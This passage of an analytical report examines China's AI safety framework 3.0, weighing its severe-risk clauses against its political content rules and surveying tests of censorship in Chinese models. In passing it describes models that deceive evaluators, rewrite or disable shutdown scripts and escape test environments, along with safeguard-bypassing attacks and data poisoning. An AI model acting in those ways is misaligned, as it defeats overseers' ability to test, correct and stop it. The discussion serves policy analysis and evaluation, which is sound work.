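The Korean news site OhmyNews gives one of the fuller foreign accounts of the political items in version 3.0, though without clause numbers. It lists illegal information that threatens national ideological security, cognitive warfare, information cocoons (feeds that show people only what they already like), damage to cultural diversity, unequal access to AI, and the limits that carbon targets impose. Version 1.0 included ideology and cognitive warfare among its application risks and also covered information cocoons and unequal access, so this part of the list has been fairly stable, while the severe-risk part has changed a great deal.

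OhmyNews considers clause 2.1.4(c) the most notable in version 3.0. Under this clause, certain countries use export controls and technological monopoly to "maliciously" cut the global AI supply chain, which creates a risk of losing access to chips, software, tools and services. The framework classifies this as an *inherent* risk of AI, which is odd because the danger comes from a foreign government's policy and would end if that policy changed. Version 1.0 also listed it as an inherent risk, in nearly the same words, and version 3.0 mainly adds services to the list of things that could become unavailable.

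This concern is partly reasonable, since a hospital that suddenly loses software updates for its AI system has a safety problem, whoever caused it. But the framework's wording also assigns blame, so anyone who endorses the whole classification is in effect endorsing a complaint against the United States.

The appendix on trustworthy AI contains a similar demand. According to OhmyNews, its principles include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. Both concern how states should treat each other, not whether a model is reliable, and are probably meant for countries that feel pressed to choose between American and Chinese technology.

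Ideology also enters the technical clauses, though less visibly. Clause 2.1.1(c) describes attackers who trick a model into bypassing its safeguards and producing "illegal information". Clause 2.1.3(a) covers false or biased content in training data, which can disturb the alignment of a model's values and lead to illegal output. AI researchers everywhere worry about attacks on safeguards and about alignment, the effort to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend. In China, illegal information includes both incitement to subvert the state and instructions for terrorism. The framework uses one phrase for both, so an engineer who follows these clauses would build one set of safeguards against both.

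### Risk grades without a measured limit

To work as a catastrophic-risk line, a clause must name a capability or event, describe a test for it, set the result that counts as crossing the line, and state what the developer must then do. The severe-risk clauses quoted above from the three versions name a capability or event at most.

Version 1.0 came closest to a threshold in its governance measures, which proposed that developers register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold" or which operate in particular industries. It gave no figure, and registration would have required developers to inform the authorities and maintain protective measures, but not to stop.

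Version 2.0 introduced the grading principles, and version 3.0 covers them in an appendix. Under principle 1.2 of version 3.0, the grade depends on a system's intelligence and on where and how widely people use it, and the response should match the grade. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades and that more detailed rules for each industry will follow. Neither its account nor the Chinese press coverage mentions a score, test result or capability that would require a developer to stop training or withdraw a model.

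The three factors improve on the filing system, which considers only a service's reach over the public. A highly capable model with few users could at least score high on intelligence. But the other two factors concern deployment, and much of the danger described in the box on shutdown and deception comes from models under test, before they have an application or any users. Whether such a model gets a high grade would depend on how the factors are combined.

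TC260 has started to turn the grading into a standard. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) records a 15 July 2026 draft for comment that sets out the steps for classifying AI applications. As the title suggests, the draft grades applications, so it may well not cover laboratory models.

The frameworks set no numerical thresholds for severe risk, ideological security or cognitive warfare. They are surveys, and numerical requirements belong in the more detailed standards below them. Political content has had such a standard since 2024, which requires a company to reach 90 percent on one test and 95 percent on another. Severe risk has no comparable standard, so its treatment looks weak beside the content rules. This imbalance reflects what TC260 has so far chosen to work out in detail.

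The reason may be partly technical. Assessors can easily count forbidden answers, but there is no agreed way to measure how close a model is to escaping control. The drafters seem to know this, since they promise to study criteria for catastrophic risk. But the difficulty of measurement can't be the whole explanation, because some limits would be easy to write. For example, a rule could require developers to suspend any model that disables its shutdown script during a test, and to report the event. Such a rule would require no new science, and the framework already describes the behaviour.

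央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report on the website of China National Radio, carries remarks on testing by officials from the institutions that drafted version 3.0. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the intended system as company self-assessment, third-party verification, and repeat inspections and spot checks by regulators. Such a system could enforce a catastrophic-risk line quite well, but there is currently no such line for inspectors to check.

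### The agent policy and the mandatory standard

TC260 is most likely to reach binding rules on severe risk through AI agents. Version 3.0 has a separate heading for agents, with clauses on stolen or excessive permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. The appendix on managing agents is about nine pages long in the Chinese text, compared with three for risk grading and two for trustworthy AI. A commentary in the state-run China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), also mentions agents in its headline.

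OhmyNews compares the appendix to personnel management. An organisation gives each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves risky operations. When the organisation retires the agent, it withdraws the credentials and stops any processes still running. China has already issued a document on agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, whose prefix marks it as technical guidance.

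In May 2026, before the framework appeared, the CAC, the state economic planner and the industry ministry issued a policy on agents. The Standard reports that the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. They must also guard against poisoned data, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Users should know what an agent has decided by itself, and should keep the final decision.

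The word "operational" narrows the idea considerably. The policy covers agents that do the wrong thing while working, such as deleting a company's records, and the people who have to stop them. An AI that seeks power over humanity would be an extreme case of the same failure, and some of the same controls would help against it. But a developer could improve its monitoring and recovery, as the policy requires, without testing whether its models conceal their abilities. The duty to "improve" is also hard to break, since almost any progress satisfies it.

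The planned mandatory standard on agent safety, still being drafted in mid-September 2026, could be much firmer. An assessor could test compliance with its planned emergency-shutdown provision by ordering an agent to stop and watching what it does. If the final text makes failure a reason to keep a product off the market, China will have a binding rule on a small but real part of loss of control. The rule's value would depend on whether the tests use agents that have some incentive to resist, and whether it also covers agents that a company runs only inside its own laboratory, where most of the incidents in the framework's box seem to have happened.

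Senior officials have also tied these risks to national security, for reasons that have little to do with content. On 1 September, Wang Lihong of the CAC called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Later that month, state security minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Chen's concern is also political, because it treats a severe risk as a threat from a rival state. A foreign reader could reject his account of American intentions and still agree that a model able to attack power grids is dangerous.

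### Whether the severe-risk clauses can stand alone

Most of the severe-risk clauses in version 3.0 are separable from the political ones, in that they would still make sense if those were deleted. The clause on deceiving evaluators and refusing shutdown does not mention ideology, the party or the Chinese state, and neither does the one on autonomous cyberattack. A foreign standards body could translate and adopt both unchanged. The principle of keeping AI under human control is also separable, as is the weapons item in version 2.0. Deleting the complaint about export controls would leave no gap in the surrounding technical clauses.

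The clauses on safeguards and training data need an adjustment, because the meaning of "illegal information" depends on each country's law. Another government could keep China's wording but apply its own law, which would make it a different rule. That might cause trouble if the two sides ever announced an agreement on the wording.

The grading system is harder to separate into catastrophic-risk and political parts. A system's grade depends partly on how many people use it, so the grade will rise with the system's influence on public opinion, and the grade alone won't show whether an official was concerned about a pandemic or a protest. A foreign body could borrow the idea of five levels, but it would have to redefine them for catastrophic risk alone. It would also have to omit the appendix on trustworthy AI or take only individual principles from it, since adopting the whole appendix would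 mean accepting China's position on sovereignty and on taking sides.

OhmyNews offers a reading that would make the safety clauses harder to separate from the political ones. It argues that Americans see AI risk as technology escaping from humans, while the Chinese see it as technology escaping from the order of state and society. If this is right, the clauses on human control also express a wish for political order, and a foreign body that adopted them would have misunderstood them. The text gives this reading some support, especially in its long list of social risks, but the box on shutdown fits it badly. A model that rewrites its shutdown script has escaped the control of the person using it, which is equally dangerous whatever that person thinks of the party. Drafters can also have a political motive for a clause that works well for people who don't share that motive.

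So the severe-risk clauses can be read or adopted without the political ones. But an outsider can't verify that a Chinese company has complied with the clause on deception, because the clause sets no test that the company could pass or fail. Even if TC260 removed every political sentence from the framework, this problem would remain.

Once the tests exist, treating political content and severe risks together could still hinder checking if regulators publish a single result for both. The mandatory agent standard is the first place to look for separate results, because the outcome of a shutdown test can be reported on its own.

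## Why mixing purposes might weaken, spare or strengthen credibility

A foreign official may call TC260's warnings about severe AI risk credible or not credible, but the word covers at least four separate beliefs:

- China's leaders fear the risk.
- They will enforce the line on Chinese companies and laboratories.
- The line will still mean the same thing when it becomes inconvenient.
- Outsiders can check whether China is keeping to it.

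An observer can hold some of these beliefs and reject others. The party might fear a runaway model and still let its laboratories take chances, because it fears falling behind the United States more. It might also enforce a rule it doesn't much care about, perhaps to keep foreign customers. An observer who can check what China does needs the other three beliefs less. People arguing about mixed purposes often establish something about one belief and then draw a conclusion about all four.

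### What a costless statement can convey

TC260 gives up very little by publishing a framework. Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing directly by sending it, nobody can verify it and it isn't binding. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can sometimes be informative. They imagine a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer with one demanding job and one easy one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she always claims high ability and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

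A Chinese warning about catastrophic risk probably lies between these cases. A government that didn't fear the risk might still want foreigners to think it did. Sheehan notes that Chinese officials worried about exclusion from international AI governance. This gave them a reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier AI risks from Britain's 2023 summit, whether or not they shared its concerns. But China has a reason to exaggerate its fear only up to a point, because if it seemed very afraid, other governments would ask for inspections and limits that an unworried government wouldn't want.

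Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this kind of situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. The sender knows something that the receiver doesn't, and the two want somewhat different actions. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth, and the messages convey more when the sender's and receiver's preferences are more similar.

In a simple textbook version, the sender's true level of concern is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the sender wants the receiver to believe a figure 0.1 too high. The sender can then convey only whether its concern is below or above 0.3. The receiver takes the low message to mean 0.15 on average and the high message to mean 0.65. A sender at exactly 0.3 wants the receiver to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so a sender below 0.3 does better with the low message. If the sender wants to exaggerate by 0.25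 or more, its messages convey nothing.

Vague promises, such as the one in version 3.0 to "actively study" criteria for catastrophic risk, may therefore show foreigners that Beijing has some concern, but not how much. In the model, disagreements matter when they make the two sides want different responses to the message. A quarrel over whether a chatbot may criticise the party doesn't by itself make China and Britain want different rules on engineered viruses. Rivalry over AI does create such a difference, because each side would gain if the other slowed down alone, so in this model it should cause more doubt than censorship does.

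Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even costless threats can convey information, because states know that it is dangerous to change how others see their intentions. Trager (2024) adds in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that such threats sometimes can't change the other side's beliefs at all in highly adversarial settings. Both articles concern threats, whereas a catastrophic-risk line is a promise of restraint, so their results apply to it only loosely.

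### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and are not estimates about China. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a government sincerely fears catastrophic AI risk and that it does not. The observer expects a sincere government to publish a catastrophic-risk line with probability 0.9, and an insincere one to do so with probability 0.6. Once the government publishes such a line, Bayes' rule gives the observer's new belief in its sincerity:

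(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

If insincere governments publish just as readily as sincere ones, the belief stays at 0.5.

Suppose the government also takes an expensive step, such as halting a valuable model that failed a shutdown test. A sincere government would do this with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.05. An observer who learned nothing from the published line would raise their probability that the government is sincere from 0.5 to about 0.91, and one who had already reached 0.6 would raise it to about 0.94. The step is strong evidence because insincere governments rarely take it, even though sincere ones take it only half the time. If the government could have halted the model but let it continue, the second observer's probability would fall from 0.6 to about 0.44.

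Mixing purposes affects the rate at which insincere governments publish. A committee listing every danger under *anquan* might include severe risks for completeness, even if nobody was worried about them. This would raise the rate from 0.6 towards 0.9, and the observer would learn less from the published line. But listing severe risks alongside food hygiene and road accidents would have the same effect. Political items would reduce credibility more than these only if they gave an insincere government an extra reason to publish, such as making its content rules look respectable abroad.

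The calculation treats the published line and the halted model as separate pieces of evidence. If one publicity campaign produced both, the halted model would add less. The calculation also covers only whether China fears the risk, not whether it would enforce its line. Suppose a sincere government would enforce its line with probability 0.5 and an insincere one with probability 0.1. Raising belief in sincerity from 0.5 to 0.91 would then raise belief in enforcement only from 0.30 to about 0.46.

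### Dissent and disaster under one word

The simplest argument that mixing weakens credibility is that it obscures motive. Because *anquan* covers both dissent and catastrophe, either concern could motivate a new rule on "AI safety". An observer who can explain the rule by the party's wish to control speech has less reason to infer that the party fears a catastrophe.

The political content rules are a good reason to doubt safety language in slogans and speeches, but a much weaker reason to doubt a specific clause. For years, according to Sheehan, senior leaders called for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and the context suggested that they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. But a wish to suppress dissent does not explain why TC260 wrote about models that disable their own shutdown scripts. TC260 may have had other motives, such as prestige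 or the chance to embarrass American companies, but these would exist even without the content rules.

### The party's own interest in control

Mixing the two purposes could also make the party's fear of losing control of AI easier to believe. The party has spent decades preventing rival centres of power, so it has an obvious reason to dislike AI that nobody controls. It also needs obedient models to control content. An expert committee of China's science ministry called in 2021 for AI to remain under human control, and Xi Jinping repeated the demand in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

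This argument is fairly persuasive about loss of control, but less so about other severe risks. The party's dislike of rival power is weak evidence of how hard it would work to stop a Chinese model from helping terrorists abroad. The wish for control might even make AI development more dangerous, because powerful AI is useful for surveillance and censorship, which gives the party a reason to build it quickly. Sheehan cites an old party phrase that Chinese policy advisers often repeat: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Leaders who believe this could sincerely fear a runaway model and still accept a good deal of risk.

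The party has an interest in control whether or not TC260 publishes anything, so that interest should raise an observer's starting belief in sincerity without making the published text more informative. If the starting belief in the worked example were 0.7, the published line would raise it to about 0.78.

### Elastic terms

Terms that officials can stretch make it harder to trust that a limit will keep its meaning. China Media Project describes sample test questions that a key body in the drafting process helped to create, and that were marketed as a supplement to the service standard. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". If officials can stretch "terrorism" to cover an artwork, a foreign reader may reasonably wonder whether they would also stretch "loss of control".

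A broad definition of subversion is useful to officials because it lets them forbid more. With severe risks, they would probably be tempted to narrow the definition instead, until a prized model falls outside it. The sample questions are still some evidence that this could happen, since they suggest that officials fit the meaning of a term to the party's needs.

Precise wording would make the standards more credible, with or without the political clauses. Two hostile readers could agree on whether an agent kept running for more than a minute after its operator ordered it to stop, though they might never agree on whether it endangered social stability. A government can still repeal a precise rule, but if it has published the rule, foreigners will notice the change.

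### Scarce testing effort

Another argument is that enforcement gives companies a reason to assign most of their testers to content. Companies have a limited number of testers, and the content rules take up much of their time. A company that neglects this work may be blocked from launching, but it faces no comparable penalty for neglecting severe-risk tests.

There is some evidence that Chinese companies neglect frontier AI safety, but it doesn't show that content rules are the cause. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary, reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, a set of international safety pledges, had fulfilled them. But it also describes compliance as patchy worldwide, and most companies outside China have no similar content rules to distract them.

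The lack of penalties for ignoring severe risks is a bigger problem than the political tests. Moving the content rules into a separate law would leave the testers with the same work. Many of them couldn't easily switch to testing for severe risks, because judging political answers takes different skills from finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. The content system might even help, because a company that already maintains question banks, keeps records and reports to a regulator has staff who could organise severe-risk tests if the regulator demanded them.

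### Costly signals and censorship

The costly act in the worked example could take several forms. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes sinking costs from tying hands. A leader sinks costs by spending in advance, as when mobilising troops, and ties hands by creating a penalty that follows only if the leader breaks the commitment, usually anger from the public at home. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal and do better on average by tying hands, although he admits that real cases don't all fit.

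For AI, a government could sink costs by building a national testing centre for severe risks. It could tie its hands by publishing a numerical limit and promising to stop any model that crosses it. In *International Institutions*, Martin (2010) observes that these institutions can also work as commitments or costly signals. The Bletchley Declaration did little as either, since it placed no new requirements on its signatories.

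Censorship makes it harder for the party to make credible commitments. Slantchev notes that scholars often argue democratic leaders can signal their preferences better because political contestation is open. If the Chinese government quietly let a laboratory exceed a published limit on catastrophic risk, the rules against harming the national image could keep newspapers and chatbots from discussing it. Content control would then make that limit less credible, even if the two never appeared in the same document. The party would still face some criticism, though. Sheehan finds that senior scientists often have a stronger voice in policy discussions in China than in the United States, and several of them have signed public warnings about extreme risks.

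A government can sink costs without a free press. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds installment costs, which a sender keeps paying over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can partly recover later. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs did so even when they were low. A permanent inspectorate with its own salaries would be an installment cost. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, appeared to involve much less spending. AI Frontiers reported that it had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website.

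### Foreign and domestic readers

A missing Chinese-language website matters because it can affect who else hears a message. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, show that one audience can make a speaker more honest towards another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unworried government would gain 2 units of reputation by pretending to foreigners that it feared AI. Its own companies would hear the same message and waste money on tests that the government considered pointless, a loss to the government of 3 units. The government would then do better to tell the truth. If the gain in reputation were 5 units, it would lie, and both audiences would have reason to ignore what it published.

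A standard that Chinese companies have to read should be more believable than a speech at a foreign summit. Mixing political content rules with safety provisions may help a little, because the content rules are part of why companies read TC260's documents closely. But the advantage disappears if companies can learn privately which clauses to ignore. The CAC could easily tell them during filing without foreign readers knowing.

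A second audience can also make statements less credible. Farrell and Gibbons point out that making all negotiating statements public could reduce treaty talks to posturing, since leaders would be speaking to their own citizens. A Chinese official might be franker about a failed safety test in a closed meeting than in a published standard.

### Verification and secrecy

Supporters of verification think this attention to motive is largely unnecessary. States with opposed values have kept arms agreements when they could check each other's conduct. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors each confirmed that the other side had destroyed its missiles. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Two treaties can't settle the question, particularly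 as the Soviet leadership changed between them, but they suggest that inspection can secure compliance when a shared text alone can't.

Sheehan mentions a more limited form of Cold War cooperation. The United States wanted even its adversary to have safeguards against accidental nuclear detonations, so it shared the technology with the Soviet Union. He adds that, as of 2024, no equivalent technology existed for AI.

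AI is also harder to inspect than a missile force. A laboratory can copy a model in secret, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Inspectors would need to test the model without its outer filters, choose their own questions and see the raw results.

Content control could get in the way of this access. The keyword libraries and question banks show what the party forbids and how companies detect it, so regulators may not want foreigners to see them. An inspector who can ask an unfiltered Chinese model about pathogens could also ask it about party leaders. This argument is an inference from how the filing system works, and a documented case of officials refusing a severe-risk inspection for that reason would make it much stronger.

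Part of the problem can be avoided. Outsiders can already test Chinese open-weight models without anyone's permission. For other models, the two sides could agree to limit inspections to weapons, cyberattacks and shutdown, which would exclude political questions. Neither approach covers a model that a laboratory keeps to itself. Secrecy is a problem outside China too. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* warns that costly signals in AI create tensions between transparency, privacy and security. An American company might be just as reluctant to give Chinese inspectors an unreleased model.

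### Legitimacy

A foreign official could believe that China will keep to a limit and still refuse, on grounds of legitimacy, to endorse the committee that wrote it. Scharpf (2003), in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, explains legitimacy by its function, which is to make people who share a belief in it feel obliged to comply with policies that go against their interests, even when they could easily avoid punishment. In modern Western states, he argues, this belief rests on trust that institutions respond to the preferences of the governed (input legitimacy) and that policies solve their common problems (output legitimacy).

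Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process of governing between input and output. It depends on whether that process is effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

TC260's severe-risk clauses could have a strong claim to output legitimacy if they worked, since almost everyone wants to prevent pandemics. The committee's input legitimacy is weak because Chinese citizens can't vote out the people who direct it. Its process is fairly open to public comment and foreign companies, but assessment results can stay secret.

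Schmidt argues that a good process can't make up for bad policy, while an oppressive or biased process makes people doubt the input and output as well. If this applies to TC260, censorship could discredit even a competent rule on pathogens, and adding more foreign companies to the working groups wouldn't repair the damage. Scharpf argues that the need for legitimacy rises with the importance of the interests and convictions that a policy violates. Blocking nerve-agent recipes offends almost nobody, but banning political criticism violates many people's deepest convictions. A standard that does both needs far more legitimacy than one that only blocks the recipes, which is a further reason to separate political control from safety.

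Some readers would object to the political clauses even if they were cleanly separated from the safety clauses. China Media Project cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton, who counts authoritarian manipulation of information through AI among the catastrophic risks. Anyone who agrees with him will see the political clauses as dangerous in themselves, however well the neighbouring clauses address weapons.

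Scharpf and Schmidt, however, wrote about the European Union and its citizens. Foreign governments are not TC260's constituents and don't have to obey it. Legitimacy theory can help explain whether those governments would adopt or praise a Chinese standard, but it is a poor guide to whether Chinese companies will follow it, since companies may comply only to keep their products on the market.

### What each view predicts

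Each of these views implies something about how foreigners will respond to Chinese statements on severe risk.

| View | What foreign governments will do | What foreign experts will do |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing hides the motive | Discount general statements about "AI safety" and give more weight to specific clauses | Argue about translation and about which risks a text covers |
| The party has its own reason to fear losing control | Seek talks on loss of control before other risks | Accept the fear as sincere but doubt that it outweighs the wish to develop |
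| Only costly acts count | Wait for China to spend money or halt a model | Track budgets, penalties and completed tests |
| Verification matters more than motive | Negotiate over tests and access despite the content rules | Develop inspection methods and test open-weight models |
| Censorship damages legitimacy | Cooperate on narrow risks but refuse to endorse TC260's documents | Borrow individual severe-risk clauses and reject the rest |

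Some behaviour would fit several of these views. A government that refuses to discuss severe risk with China may do so because it objects to censorship or because the two countries are rivals. A better test would compare its reaction to a mixed Chinese text with its reaction to a Chinese text on severe risk that has no political clauses. If it distrusts both equally, the mixing probably isn't the main reason for its distrust. If China took a step that required real sacrifice, and foreign confidence rose sharply while the content rules stayed in place, mixing would look like a fairly small obstacle.

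## What tests of Chinese models show about political answers and severe-risk safeguards

Outsiders can test the models that Chinese companies release, although they can't see what TC260's drafters fear. These tests can show how much political rules shape the models' answers, and whether the same models refuse to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Evaluators have rarely measured both in one model, so the comparison relies on studies that used different questions, languages and model versions.

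Test results can depend on how the tester reaches the model. On a hosted service, such as a chatbot app, the company runs the model and can add filters that block a question, an answer or a search result. Someone who downloads open weights runs the model without those filters, so any political behaviour that remains must come from training. Many researchers use an API, which lets software query a model on somebody else's server. An API may include the filters, depending on who runs it.

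### Political answers in DeepSeek's open weights

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, censors political answers even when people run it on their own machines. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested it with questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. They drew up a list of 96 topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but that China Digital Times, a media organisation, had archived. They then took questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored.

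The discarding step was needed to avoid counting ordinary safety refusals as political censorship. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, for example, declined about 83 percent of an existing public set of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, because many of them asked for something harmful.

R1 refused only 2.7 percent of the 10,030 questions outright. For the other 97.3 percent, it skipped the reasoning it normally writes out first and gave a stock answer favourable to China, such as a declaration that Taiwan has always been Chinese. The service standard rewards this behaviour, since its must-answer bank penalises models that avoid subjects such as history and the political system. But this doesn't prove that a standard caused the behaviour. GB/T 45654 took effect only after R1's release, so any pressure from a standard would have come from its predecessor, TC260-003.

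Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 censored, so the 10,030 questions don't show how often it censors political questions in general. For a fairer estimate, they had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics, and more than 90 percent on 86. Its lowest rate was about two-thirds, on the Great Leap Forward. Chinese censors care about all of these topics, and someone who asked R1 about tax policy would probably see much less censorship.

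The behaviour seems to come mainly from a late stage of R1's training. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1, censored 13.4 percent of the same questions. DeepSeek also released six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and none of them censored more than 0.3 percent. If Chinese web text were the main cause, V3 should have behaved much more like R1. The contrast between V3 and R1 is somewhat exaggerated, though, because the questions were chosen for R1's failures and V3 may fail on others.

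### Refusals and false answers in nine models

Pan and Xu's peer-reviewed study, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, covers more companies. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics through APIs, usually in 100 separate conversations per model. The questions concern events that Chinese social media censored, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked.

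When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, summarises the Chinese range as 30 to 60 percent, which leaves out ChatGLM, the only one of the four that dates from before the Interim Measures took effect. ChatGLM's low rate fits the idea that regulation drives refusals, but Pan and Xu point out that the model's academic origins might also explain it.

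The researchers also counted answers that missed the key facts completely. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers did, against 6 to 10 percent for the American models. Baichuan refused most often, but only about 8 percent of its answers missed the key facts completely. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Some of these answers may be ordinary mistakes by models that had learned little about the subject. Whatever the cause, a user will notice a refusal but may well believe a false answer, so ranking models by refusals alone can put the less misleading model last.

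Pan and Xu tested two other explanations for the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive questions in the set, but Chinese models should have done badly on those too if they were just weaker or built for customers with other interests. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the language of the question made less difference than whether the model was Chinese or American. Language should have mattered most if the censored Chinese internet were the main cause. These results are fairly good evidence that companies restrict answers on purpose, although the study is observational and Pan and Xu don't claim to prove causation.

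The figures are a poor guide to current products because Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023 and three of the four Chinese models are from that year. DeepSeek's 36 percent is also hard to reconcile with the results for R1's open weights, which almost never refused outright in Chinese and gave stock answers instead. The two studies' different questions may explain the difference, but so could a filter in front of the model in the API that Pan and Xu used.

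### CAISI's scores and the effect of language

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, most of them about capability. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The political question set had 190 questions, according to the security news site iHLS.

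The rates behind that ratio are fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading party claims in 5 percent of its answers in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for the American models. In English, that is a difference of two or three answers per hundred questions on these subjects.

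CAISI found a wider gap between languages in Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Its answers agreed with an average of about 26 percent of party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The Chinese score was close to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had expanded its question set since September, so comparing these scores with the earlier ones can't show whether Chinese models are getting more political.

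CAISI calls this result a measure of censorship, but it measures agreement with party talking points, not refusal to answer. A model that declined every question would agree with none of them and might appear largely uncensored. The difference between agreement and refusal may partly explain why Pan and Xu found that a model's origin mattered more than the language of the question, while Kimi's agreement with the party depended heavily on language. A foreign buyer who tested Kimi only in English would miss most of its political slant.

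Some of the slant in Chinese-language answers has little to do with Chinese developers. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which no Chinese regulator tested, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. The likely cause is the Chinese text they learned from, much of which repeats official positions. Comparing Chinese and American models in the same language would therefore better isolate the effect of Chinese rules, though the developers may still have used different data.

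A model can also promote official views on subjects not usually considered forbidden. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* tested China-linked models from ten companies in several languages, and describes subtle guidance on religion and culture as well as the familiar sensitive topics. Tests built from lists of censored events would miss the guidance on religion and culture, so refusal rates probably understate the political content of the answers. But guidance is harder to score than a refusal, and two careful readers could disagree about whether an answer on Buddhism contains any.

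The Swedish agency and CAISI both have an interest in the results. The agency's job is to counter foreign influence, and NIST's announcement of CAISI's evaluation quotes the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who calls it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concludes that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index shows a steadier gap in capability between the two countries than CAISI does. To score political answers, CAISI also has to decide which Chinese claims count as misleading. Its general finding is still believable, because two groups of academics reached a similar one with their own questions, but its exact ratio is less trustworthy.

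### Side effects on other work

Political training could also damage answers that have nothing to do with politics. In 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike claimed that DeepSeek's model writes less secure code when the prompt contains words that are politically sensitive in China. If this is right, a programmer who mentions that a customer is in Taiwan might get less secure code than one who mentions Japan. Content control would then also be a technical safety problem, because it could put hidden faults in hospital or bank systems.

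CrowdStrike sells protection against such faults, so its claim needs independent replication. A good test would run the same programming tasks many times on the same weights, with a sensitive place name, a neutral one and none. It would also run the tasks on models from other countries, because some unusual words might confuse any model. Even a clear difference wouldn't show that DeepSeek had intended it.

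An experiment in *R1dacted* shows how such an effect could arise by accident. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model from Alibaba on 1,000 examples of reasoning plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of those answers included, the model gave censored responses to 95.5 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also began to censor other political topics, and it more often answered biology, chemistry and physics questions without writing out any reasoning.

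Scores on ordinary tests changed little. The model trained on 30 censored examples scored 81 percent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 85 percent for the model trained on none, and did slightly better on a science benchmark. So the effects of a little political training can spread to unrelated tasks without making the model obviously worse at them. This makes CrowdStrike's claim more plausible, but Naseh and colleagues did not test whether the models wrote secure code.

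Pan and Xu found a milder case in which DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a rule about politics can affect ordinary travel questions.

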